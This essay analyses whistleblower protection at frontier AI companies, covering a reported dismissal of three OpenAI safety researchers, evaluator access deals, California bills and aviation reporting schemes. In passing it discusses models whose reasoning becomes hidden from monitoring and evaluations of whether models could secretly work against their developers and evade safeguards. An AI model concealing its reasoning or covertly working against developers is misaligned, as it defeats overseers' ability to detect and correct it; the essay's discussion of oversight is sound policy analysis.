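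Two invented industries show the problem. Each has 1,000 reports and 52 cases of retaliation, of which 48 involve internal reports, or 92%.

| | Reports | Cases of retaliation | Risk per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industry, internal | 960 | 48 | 5% |
| First industry, external | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Second industry, internal | 500 | 48 | 9.6% |
| Second industry, external | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |

Reporting outside the company doubles the risk of retaliation in the first industry, while reporting only internally makes it 12 times as likely in the second. Someone who knew only the 92% figure couldn't tell which industry she worked in. The first is probably more realistic, since most people mention a problem to a manager before they think of calling a regulator. Court cases also distort the picture because many people who suffer retaliation never sue.

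Figures on people who win SEC awards would have a similar weakness. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Those 47 are too unusual a group to show what normally happens to people who report internally, no matter how many of them had done so first.

If a frontier AI company published how many internal reports it received and what happened to the people who made them, its staff could directly estimate the risk of reporting.

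### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute that followed is the most prominent test yet of whether OpenAI keeps its promise to people who raise concerns, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did so here.

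The background is a disagreement about how much of a model's reasoning people should be able to follow. Many current models write intermediate steps on a scratchpad before they answer, and researchers read these steps to catch misbehaviour. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build designs that hide the scratchpad. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

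Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the inquiry. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company opened an investigation into the leak. Security staff questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the researchers into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

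Each of them reports hearing a different reason. The accounts in this table come from the Journal's investigation and from NPR's, which appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
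| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a message by mistake and reported it |

On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, saying they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and denying that they were The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to go ahead with its plan to bring in outside assessors, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety researchers continue talking to outside colleagues. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he had spent months warning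 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed the company dismissed him because of those warnings.

OpenAI denied it the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They also agreed with the letter that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to keep frontier models open to monitoring.

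OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that staff didn't have approval to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the paper that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but had not published details of the alleged violations.

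### What the public evidence supports

Wiblin considers the reasons weak and probably a pretext, partly because they differed from person to person. The differences alone are weak evidence, since three people can each break a different rule, but they are more suspicious because all three were dismissed at the same time after a single investigation. If the researchers' accounts are accurate, OpenAI also refused to put its reasons in writing, which makes a pretext easier to suspect.

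OpenAI's account is also plausible. A leak of some of the company's most valuable secrets apparently did occur. Automatic deletion removes messages that could have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which may be right, but a common practice can still break an employer's rules. The company also has fair reasons not to publish everything it found. Describing exactly what someone leaked could reveal the secret to rivals, and employers usually keep personnel matters private.

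Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI has not shown publicly that any of them did, and the researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. Balesni hoped that the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, the company treated them unfairly without intending to silence anyone.

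OpenAI could produce better evidence without revealing model designs by letting an independent lawyer read the investigation file and report whether each of the three broke a written rule that existed at the time. The lawyer could also compare them with the other employees security staff questioned. If colleagues who used disappearing messages but stayed out of safety debates kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

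The case also shows a gap in OpenAI's promises: its policy protects an employee who tells an executive that a new design is dangerous, but not one who discusses it with an outside researcher. If an employee does both, the company can dismiss her for talking to the researcher while insisting that it welcomed her internal warning. She will struggle to prove which conversation led to her dismissal.

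In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, sees hypocrisy in OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for allegedly sharing it. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose commitments include working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The promise and the dismissals don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can sensibly want its secrets to reach auditors only through approved routes. But it then has to tell staff clearly what those routes are, and Korbak complains that such rules are missing.

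Anthropic set a clearer rule in October, when it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access". It told employees to share information with them but excluded listed categories, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An employee can therefore tell before a conversation whether she is risking her job. The rule doesn't settle who should hear about dangerous designs, though, because the exception would cover the kind of secret at issue at OpenAI.

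### How an unexplained dismissal affects the people who stay

An unexplained dismissal can make staff more cautious even if it doesn't prove retaliation. Suppose employees at a company think there is a 50% chance that their managers retaliate. In a given year, a company that retaliates has a 30% chance of dismissing prominent critics without a clear explanation. A fair company has a 10% chance, because critics sometimes break rules too. After such a dismissal, the employees should think it 75% likely that their managers retaliate.

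An independent review could repair some of the damage. Suppose it would confirm real misconduct in 80% of cases at a fair company and 20% at one that retaliates. A confirmation would then lower employees' estimate of the chance that the company retaliates to about 43%, slightly below where it started. A denial by the company's leaders would barely change the estimate, because both kinds of company would issue one.

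The three researchers claim that this fear has already spread at OpenAI. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that employees could conclude that they "could be next, without being told why". The researchers are in a bitter dispute with the company and are passing on what unnamed colleagues told them. OpenAI's leaders say that employees argue about safety every day. Neither side gives figures, such as the number of internal reports before and after 1 October.

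A survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University could help. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. Its questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and how companies evaluate reports. AIWI plans to publish the results but won't compare or rank the companies, so the survey can't show whether OpenAI's staff became more afraid than Anthropic's. Respondents volunteer and don't have to name their employer.

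The survey also shows how hard it is to promise anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect impostors. That metadata may not identify anyone, but the contradiction could reasonably put off an anxious employee. She would have even more reason to doubt an anonymous channel run by the company she wants to report.

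### Can outside assessors check what a company promises?

Outside assessors could make a company's promises more believable by seeing how it works from the inside. Altman pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but judges that the access falls short of Altman's pledge.

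Apollo has six people working with OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Someone who knew that colleagues had skipped a test could usefully tell them, even though their job is not to investigate how the company treats whistleblowers.

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. An employee who wanted to speak in confidence would therefore reveal her identity to OpenAI by asking. The assessors also can't read the company's internal chat. OpenAI responds that they can ask to talk to more people and that it expects to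 deepen the arrangement over time.

Even an approved employee's account might not reach the public. Apollo can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can at least learn that the company withheld something. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

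Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't have the final say over much of what its investigators examine. The signalling example supports this objection. Honest outside reports would cost a careless company far more than a careful one, so the public could learn something about a company from its willingness to grant unrestricted access. But if control over staff interviews and publication cuts the careless company's cost from 12 to 6, that company can also profit from joining the programme, and the public then learns little from seeing a company join.

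By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving the promised access and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors could examine the company's largest training run of its kind, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. It is mildly encouraging that Meinke could complain openly while his team was still working with OpenAI, but an employee with a similar complaint would have had much more to lose.

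### Do regulators, customers or investors reward protection?

In the signalling example, being seen as careful was worth 8, but someone has to provide that reward. Job candidates might provide part of it, although the evidence from hiring is thin. Prosecutors reward companies that find and disclose their own crimes, but that doesn't help when a danger is legal.

Legislators seem to respond more to how a company treats particular people than to its written policy. OpenAI's policy was the most comprehensive any frontier AI company had published when it appeared in January 2026, but a disputed episode involving three researchers still brought the company more scrutiny. In October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers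 had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also wanted the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

Corporate customers have some reason to value whistleblower protection, because a hidden fault in a model can damage their own business. But a bank choosing between two AI systems can ask for test results, a security audit or a promise of compensation if something fails. These all bear more directly on the product than the developer's treatment of its staff does. The bank would value protection more if it doubted the test results, since protected employees could reveal that someone had falsified them.

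Investors' interests conflict, particularly as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare for stock-market listings. Existing shareholders who plan to sell may gain if bad news stays inside the company until they have sold, while the people buying their shares would want to know beforehand. A company that wanted the buyers' trust could put audited figures on internal reports and retaliation in its prospectus, which describes its business to investors. Materially false statements there can expose a company to lawsuits, so investors would have more reason to believe the figures than if they appeared only on its website. After the listing, Sarbanes-Oxley could also protect an employee who reported that the company had misled investors with those figures.

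## What do companies fear it will cost, and how large are those costs?

AI companies mainly fear that protecting whistleblowers will let secrets out and encourage unfounded reports. Nobody has published figures on what protection has cost an AI company, so we have to estimate each cost from other evidence. Most of these costs look small for a company that keeps reports confidential. The main exception is a delayed release, which can cost more than the whole protection programme if customers move to a rival in the meantime.

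A company's direct costs can differ from its competitive losses. A $2 million investigation hardly changes its place in the market, while a leaked training method may let a competitor catch up even if the leak has no direct cost.

### What companies told California's lawmakers

The best record of the companies' own views comes from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the California Assembly, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

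In July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that whistleblower protections made sense, but that the draft bill could lead to "spurious 'whistleblowing' that leaks IP [intellectual property] or disrupts companies". The company asked legislators to protect only reports that a developer had lied about its safety protocol or failed to follow it. It also wanted them to exclude contractors, because the draft seemed to cover "anything from data labelers to food vendors".

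Most of that letter concerned other duties. Anthropic mainly objected to letting the state punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. It also opposed a new state agency, rules on pricing, and checks on the customers of cloud-computing firms. It did not oppose liability itself, and proposed that developers share responsibility for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan had contributed to it.

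Legislators accepted some of these requests but did not narrow the whistleblower clauses. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the clauses were still "overly expansive" and "subject to abuse". But it listed the clauses under miscellaneous issues, said the burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state applied the law sensibly, and thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

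OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 without mentioning whistleblowers. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI may still have worried about the whistleblower clauses, but it was in a poor position to complain about them because its exit agreements had caused a scandal three months earlier.

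Opposition to SB 53, the law California passed a year later, came mostly from trade associations. The California Assembly reported that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions as one of several concessions to opponents, so some opponents probably disliked covering them. No individual AI company openly opposed the bill, according to Transformer. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, three days after the date of the narrowed text.

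Anthropic's later answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that it feared the law more than the reports themselves. It claimed to protect contractors, as well as staff whose concerns involve no broken policy, although it had asked California to leave both groups out of the law. A company can safely promise more than it would accept in a law, because it decides whether it has kept its own promise.

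Share prices could show whether investors took these fears seriously, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when California debated the two bills.

### Leaked secrets and research results

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and methods for training a model more cheaply both qualify. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours stronger whistleblower protection, concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would be dangerous. Under such a law, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research, and public disclosures could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability.

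Actual proposals are much narrower. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report dangers only if they report to suitable government officials or inside the company (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). It would not protect a worker who took the same facts to a newspaper or a watchdog group.

SB 53 also exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public-records law. The Attorney General may share them within government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. Some risk remains, because each additional official who reads a report could leak it or lose it to a hacker.

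How much a disclosure harms a company depends largely on who receives it. If the Attorney General learns a training method and keeps it confidential, the company loses nothing to its rivals. If one competitor learns it, the company loses some of its lead over that competitor. If a newspaper prints it, every competitor benefits.

Many safety reports don't need to reveal any secrets. The engineer who found the skipped explosives test can name the model, the missing test and the release date without explaining how the company trained the model. Reporting a danger without revealing secrets is much harder when the danger comes from the design itself, as in the dispute at OpenAI over techniques that make a model's reasoning harder to follow.

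A company should also count only the additional leaks that protecting whistleblowers would cause. Someone who wants to sell secrets to a competitor can already do so, and a promise not to punish honest reports wouldn't make that legal. A trusted internal channel could prevent some leaks. Many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample raised the problem internally before going outside, and some might not have gone outside if a manager had dealt with it.

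Neither of Anthropic's letters gives an example of a whistleblower leaking intellectual property. This is only mildly reassuring, because frontier AI companies had barely begun to offer whistleblower protection in 2024, and a company that suffered such a leak might not want to publicize it. Companies have reason to fear leaks if employees may tell anyone anything, but much less reason if employees may only tell a compliance officer or the Attorney General about a skipped test.

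### Mistaken and dishonest reports

Some reports will be wrong. An employee may misunderstand what she saw, or she may invent a concern because she expects to lose her job and hopes a report will make her harder to fire.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested the second possibility in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. In each round, a student playing an employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed another player. A student playing the employee chose whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor had to pay to find out whether the employer had broken the rule. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee and hire a replacement.

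Half of the employees were less productive than the replacement, so employers wanted to dismiss them whatever they reported. Nobody had protection in one version of the game, while in the other anyone who filed a report kept her job, whether or not the report was true. Each version had 120 of the study's 648 players.

| What players did | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
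| More productive employees reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutors investigated after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Employers of less productive employees broke the rule | 38% | 39% |
| Employers of more productive employees broke the rule | 42% | 56% |

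Protection produced more true reports, but unfounded ones rose faster. These rates imply that about 71% of reports were true without protection and about 57% with it. Under the game's payoffs, prosecutors gained from investigating only if wrongdoing was more than two-thirds likely, so it isn't surprising that they became choosier. The rates also imply that prosecutors uncovered about 61% of the wrongdoing with protection and 71% without it. However, Mechtenberg and colleagues found in further versions of the game that unfounded reports did not fully explain why prosecutors investigated less.

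The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for an AI company. Filing a report guaranteed the student's job, and employers otherwise dismissed nearly all the less productive employees. A company that promises not to retaliate can still dismiss someone for poor work if it can show that this was the reason. The students also met new partners every round, whereas a researcher who falsely accuses a colleague has to keep working with them. But the main results were similar when the researchers removed the employers' financial reason to dismiss less productive employees, so the desire to protect a job can't explain all the unfounded reports.

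Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that the U.S. Labor Department's workplace-safety agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. But those cases concern retaliation, and a worker whose original report was true can still lose because she can't prove why her employer punished her.

A report can also be both self-serving and correct. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a practitioner who complained in 2004 about whistleblowers who raised issues with some merit, but did so to protect themselves from the consequences of marginal performance. Such people are irritating to manage, but if the issue is a missing safety test, the company gains as much from hearing about it from them as from an employee with purer motives.

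Honest mistakes may be the bigger problem at AI companies, because their safety rules are new and often vague. Anthropic told California that it had spent months refining its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found "many ambiguities" when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Sensible employees could easily disagree about whether a launch broke such a policy. The informal inquiries that Anthropic introduced in 2026 are an inexpensive remedy.

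A company could instead protect only people whose reports turn out to be true. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found in *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of their study, that stricter, "fact-based" protection reduced the damage from fraudulent claims. They later revised the paper substantially, so this result deserves less weight than the figures in the table.

Protecting only reports that prove true would also silence many people with good reasons to worry. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the missing test would have revealed a fault. If the company protects her only when there was a fault, she has a 40% chance of being unprotected. Under a reasonable-cause standard, she is protected if her evidence justified the worry at the time, so she can report it without having to run the test herself.

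### Staff time spent on investigations

Bullock and Arnold call whistleblower laws minimally burdensome because a company can comply with the federal bill just by not retaliating. That is fair for a law that only bans retaliation, but a functioning reporting channel takes more work, since someone has to read the reports, interview people and reply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives 100 reports a year. Eighty take 10 hours each to resolve and 20 take 150 hours each, for a total of 3,800 hours, or about two full-time jobs. At $300 an hour, that costs $1.14 million a year, which is very little for a large frontier company.

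A company might worry about who has to do the work. If a five-person safety-testing team does a fifth of those hours, each member loses 152 hours a year, or nearly four working weeks. The channel could then delay the tests it is supposed to protect. Anthropic raised a similar worry about a different duty in SB 1047, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It said the deadline was more likely to distract people responding to an incident than to help.

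The usual answer is triage, in which a compliance officer sorts the reports first and sends only the serious ones to experts. If the officer can settle half of the long cases in 10 hours each, the company saves 1,400 hours a year, worth $420,000. But in the earlier example of a protection programme, each serious fault that staff reported early saved the company $38 million if it paid the whole cost of faults found late. Triage would therefore lose money if the officer wrongly closed a serious report more than about once every 90 years. A company should use triage mainly to decide who looks at a report first, and let the reporter ask for a second opinion.

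### Delayed releases

A report about a skipped test can delay a release while the safety team runs the test. OpenAI's executives reportedly had such a delay in mind when they answered two employees who had warned them about poor monitoring.

The cost of a delay depends on whether customers wait. Suppose a new model would bring in an additional $10 million a day. A week's delay costs $70 million if those sales disappear, but only $7 million if 90% of them happen a week later. If a rival releases its own model during that week and 1% of customers switch permanently, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion loses $200 million a year. Most of the potential cost therefore comes from losing customers to rivals, and it is smaller if those rivals are also delayed by their own tests.

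This weakens the financial case for protection in the earlier example, which assumed each early repair would cost only $2 million. If the company bears a quarter of the cost of faults found late, the $5 million programme pays for itself only if early repairs average less than about $6.7 million. A delay costing $7 million on every repair would raise the average to $9 million, making the programme unprofitable. If only one repair in five required such a delay, the average would be $3.4 million and the programme would still pay for itself.

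Protection doesn't let the engineer stop a release. Her managers can read her report, decide the risk is small and go ahead. If they choose to wait, the delay is mostly the time needed to run a test the company had tried to skip. The company can shorten that delay by encouraging people to report sooner. If the engineer speaks up on the day her team drops the test, the team may have time to run it without moving the release date.

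### Evidence for lawsuits and regulators

An internal report creates a written record that the company knew about a problem. If the company ignores an engineer's warning about its model and someone later uses the model to plan an attack, the victims' lawyers will want that record. Without it, they may struggle to show that anyone at the company understood the danger.

This fear would have been more serious under SB 1047 than it is under SB 53. SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $500 million to train, a first penalty could have reached $50 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower's report to the state can lead to a much smaller penalty. That may help explain why protecting whistleblowers became less controversial. Bullock and Arnold note that Martin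 Casado, of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to SB 53. The firm had warned that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

Private lawsuits could still be expensive. Under the liability rule that Anthropic proposed in 2024, the quality of a company's safety plan would have helped determine whether it had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. In such a case, a record of unanswered warnings would badly hurt the company's defense, but proof that it had investigated each warning and fixed the problems it found would be some of its best evidence.

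A company that responds to internal reports therefore has less to fear from keeping them than one that ignores them. But it may still be at a disadvantage against a rival that discourages staff from writing anything down, because the rival has fewer records for opponents in a lawsuit to find. The company can reduce this risk by having lawyers direct the investigation under attorney-client privilege, but that gives the person who reported less reason to trust the process.

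### Weaker managers and guarded colleagues

Executives also fear that their companies will become "unmanageable", as Transformer puts it. A manager may hesitate to criticise or dismiss a poor performer who has filed a report, because doing so will look like retaliation. In the cases SB 53 covers, the company may also need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. A company should usually be able to provide this if it keeps honest performance records from the start, but will find it much harder if it gives everyone glowing reviews until it wants to dismiss them.

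Whistleblowing can also distort how a company rewards work when managers have something to hide. In a 2012 theoretical model, the economists Guido Friebel and Sergei Guriev showed that wrongdoers may in effect bribe colleagues who could expose them, which weakens the incentive to work hard. For instance, a research director might promote everyone who knows about a skipped test, so promotions would no longer depend on good research.

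Another experiment at the University of Hamburg, run with 147 students in June 2016, examined trust between managers and staff. A student playing a manager could embezzle money at a third player's expense, and a student playing the employee could report it. Every report led to an investigation. The manager could also cooperate by sending the employee money, which the experimenters tripled, in the hope that she would return some. A hostile manager could take money from her instead.

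The experimenters tried two kinds of protection. Under immunity, the manager could not take money from an employee who had reported. Under anonymity, the manager learned about the report only after deciding whether to cooperate.

| Protection | Managers who embezzled | Employees willing to report embezzlement | Employees willing to report falsely | Managers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 72% | 13% | 30% |
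| Immunity | 24% | 87% | 31% | 26% |
| Anonymity | 32% | 84% | 22% | 34% |
| Both | 8% | 89% | 54% | 17% |

With both protections, embezzlement almost disappeared, but managers cooperated only half as often as they did under anonymity alone. Neither protection alone had a statistically significant effect on cooperation.

A company's owners have little reason to preserve some of the trust that was lost. Managers who embezzled tended to cooperate more after an employee did not report it, apparently because they took silence as a sign of loyalty. But false reports also became much more common, and managers who expect false accusations may reasonably keep their distance from honest staff too.

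Wrongdoing fell sharply in the experiment where every report led to an investigation, but did not fall in the one where prosecutors could ignore reports. This fits the view that protection deters misconduct only if managers expect someone to follow up, but the comparison is only suggestive because the games differed in other ways.

Neither experiment measured whether people stop thinking aloud, which might be the most serious harm to a research company. A researcher who expects a colleague to report every half-formed doubt may put less in writing and invite fewer people to meetings. Safety work would suffer first, because it depends on people admitting what they haven't tested. A company could check for this with regular anonymous surveys, before and after it strengthens its protections, that ask staff whether they feel free to discuss mistakes.

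### What the safeguards take from the reporter

A company can design its policy to reduce most of these costs, but nearly every safeguard makes reporting less useful or more dangerous for the employee.

| Safeguard | Cost it reduces | What the reporter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting reports only to named, confidential recipients | Leaks | If the recipient does nothing, she can't safely go to a journalist or an outside expert. |
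| Letting staff describe a problem but not copy code, weights or designs | Leaks | She has less proof, and the company controls the rest. |
| Requiring reasonable cause | Mistaken and dishonest reports | She has to judge the strength of her evidence before anyone has investigated. |
| Protecting only reports of broken company policies | Mistaken reports and staff time | She has no protection for a danger that the policy overlooks. |
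| Triage by a compliance officer | Staff time | A non-expert may close her report too early. |
| Investigations under attorney-client privilege | Evidence for lawsuits | She may be unable to see the file if she has to sue. |
| Excluding reports made after a performance review has begun | Weaker managers | A manager who hears that she is about to complain can start a review first. |

Together, these losses matter more than each does alone. An engineer who can speak only to Compliance, cannot bring the test logs and has no appeal relies entirely on one officer's judgement. A company that wants useful reports should choose safeguards that address what it fears. If it worries mostly about secrets, it can require that reports go to people bound by confidentiality and still let staff report any serious danger.

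Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy protects only reports of broken policies. This is the worst choice for the engineer, because no policy required the explosives test.

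## What happened in industries that protected safety reports earlier?

Protecting people who report safety problems has brought American aviation millions of warnings, though nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented. American nuclear power shows how expensive it can be when staff are afraid to report problems. The evidence from English hospitals is weak. In all three industries the government did much to start this protection, and frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that helped protection work in aviation.

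### NASA's reporting system for aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

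The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had good reason to avoid it, since the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences for the mistakes they described. The FAA recognised this problem and asked NASA to receive the reports instead, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, mostly with the FAA's money, so airlines don't have to pay for it or agree to join.

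Anyone can send NASA a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved. They also return the slip with the reporter's name and keep no copy, unless the report describes a crime or an accident. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

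Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can't use a report to NASA in an enforcement case unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
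- the pilot can prove that she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The returned slip provides that proof, so a pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude has a selfish reason to report it promptly, even if she thinks nobody noticed.

This bargain wouldn't help the engineer who found the skipped explosives test. She has broken no rule, so she faces no government penalty to waive. She has more to fear from her manager, and ASRS doesn't stop employers from punishing their employees.

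### Agreements between airlines, unions and the regulator

Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) also limit what the employer can do. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* notes that pilots historically worried mainly about the FAA, while flight attendants worried mainly about discipline from their airline. An AI researcher is in much the same position as the flight attendants.

An airline, its employees' union and the FAA set up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) by signing an agreement. A committee with one representative from each reviews every report and tries to reach a consensus on whether to accept it and what to do about the problem. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report.

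Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action against an employee whose report the review committee accepts. In most cases the company can't use the report to discipline anyone either, even if the committee rejects it. The committee may require extra training, which stays out of the employee's personnel file, but employees who don't complete it lose their protection.

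The protection has large exceptions. The committee excludes reports involving reckless or intentional violations, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. It may also exclude reports from someone who keeps making the same mistake. The airline can still discipline an employee if it learns about the event independently of her report.

ASAPs work best for people who admit their own honest mistakes, but an AI whistleblower is more likely to report a decision by someone else, often someone more senior. An airline loses little by forgiving a pilot who misread an instrument. An AI company may find it much harder to welcome a report that its head of research skipped a test to meet a deadline.

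Airlines join an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) voluntarily, and any party can withdraw at any time. But aviation rules on safety management require airlines to give staff a way to report problems without fear of reprisal, and the FAA accepts an ASAP as one way to meet that requirement. Airlines therefore have more choice over how to protect staff who report problems than over whether to protect them. Airlines that join pay for a programme manager, a database, training and the time of the committee that reviews reports, and they give up some of their power to discipline staff.

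The programmes spread quickly. In May 2000 the scheme was still a test for pilots at one airline, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. By January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 agreements covering different groups of staff, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's report *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009).

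The watchdog had started its audit after an engine killed a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006. He was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's representative on the committee, a former pilot for the same airline, later gave the airline confidential information from a complaint about the decision.

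The pilots received warning letters. An FAA inspector objected that a death deserved a thorough investigation, and the auditors agreed that accidents didn't belong in the programme, because the government investigates them anyway. The auditors also found that some committees treated ASAP as an amnesty and thought any corrective action inappropriate. Some pilots, by contrast, regarded even extra simulator training as a punishment.

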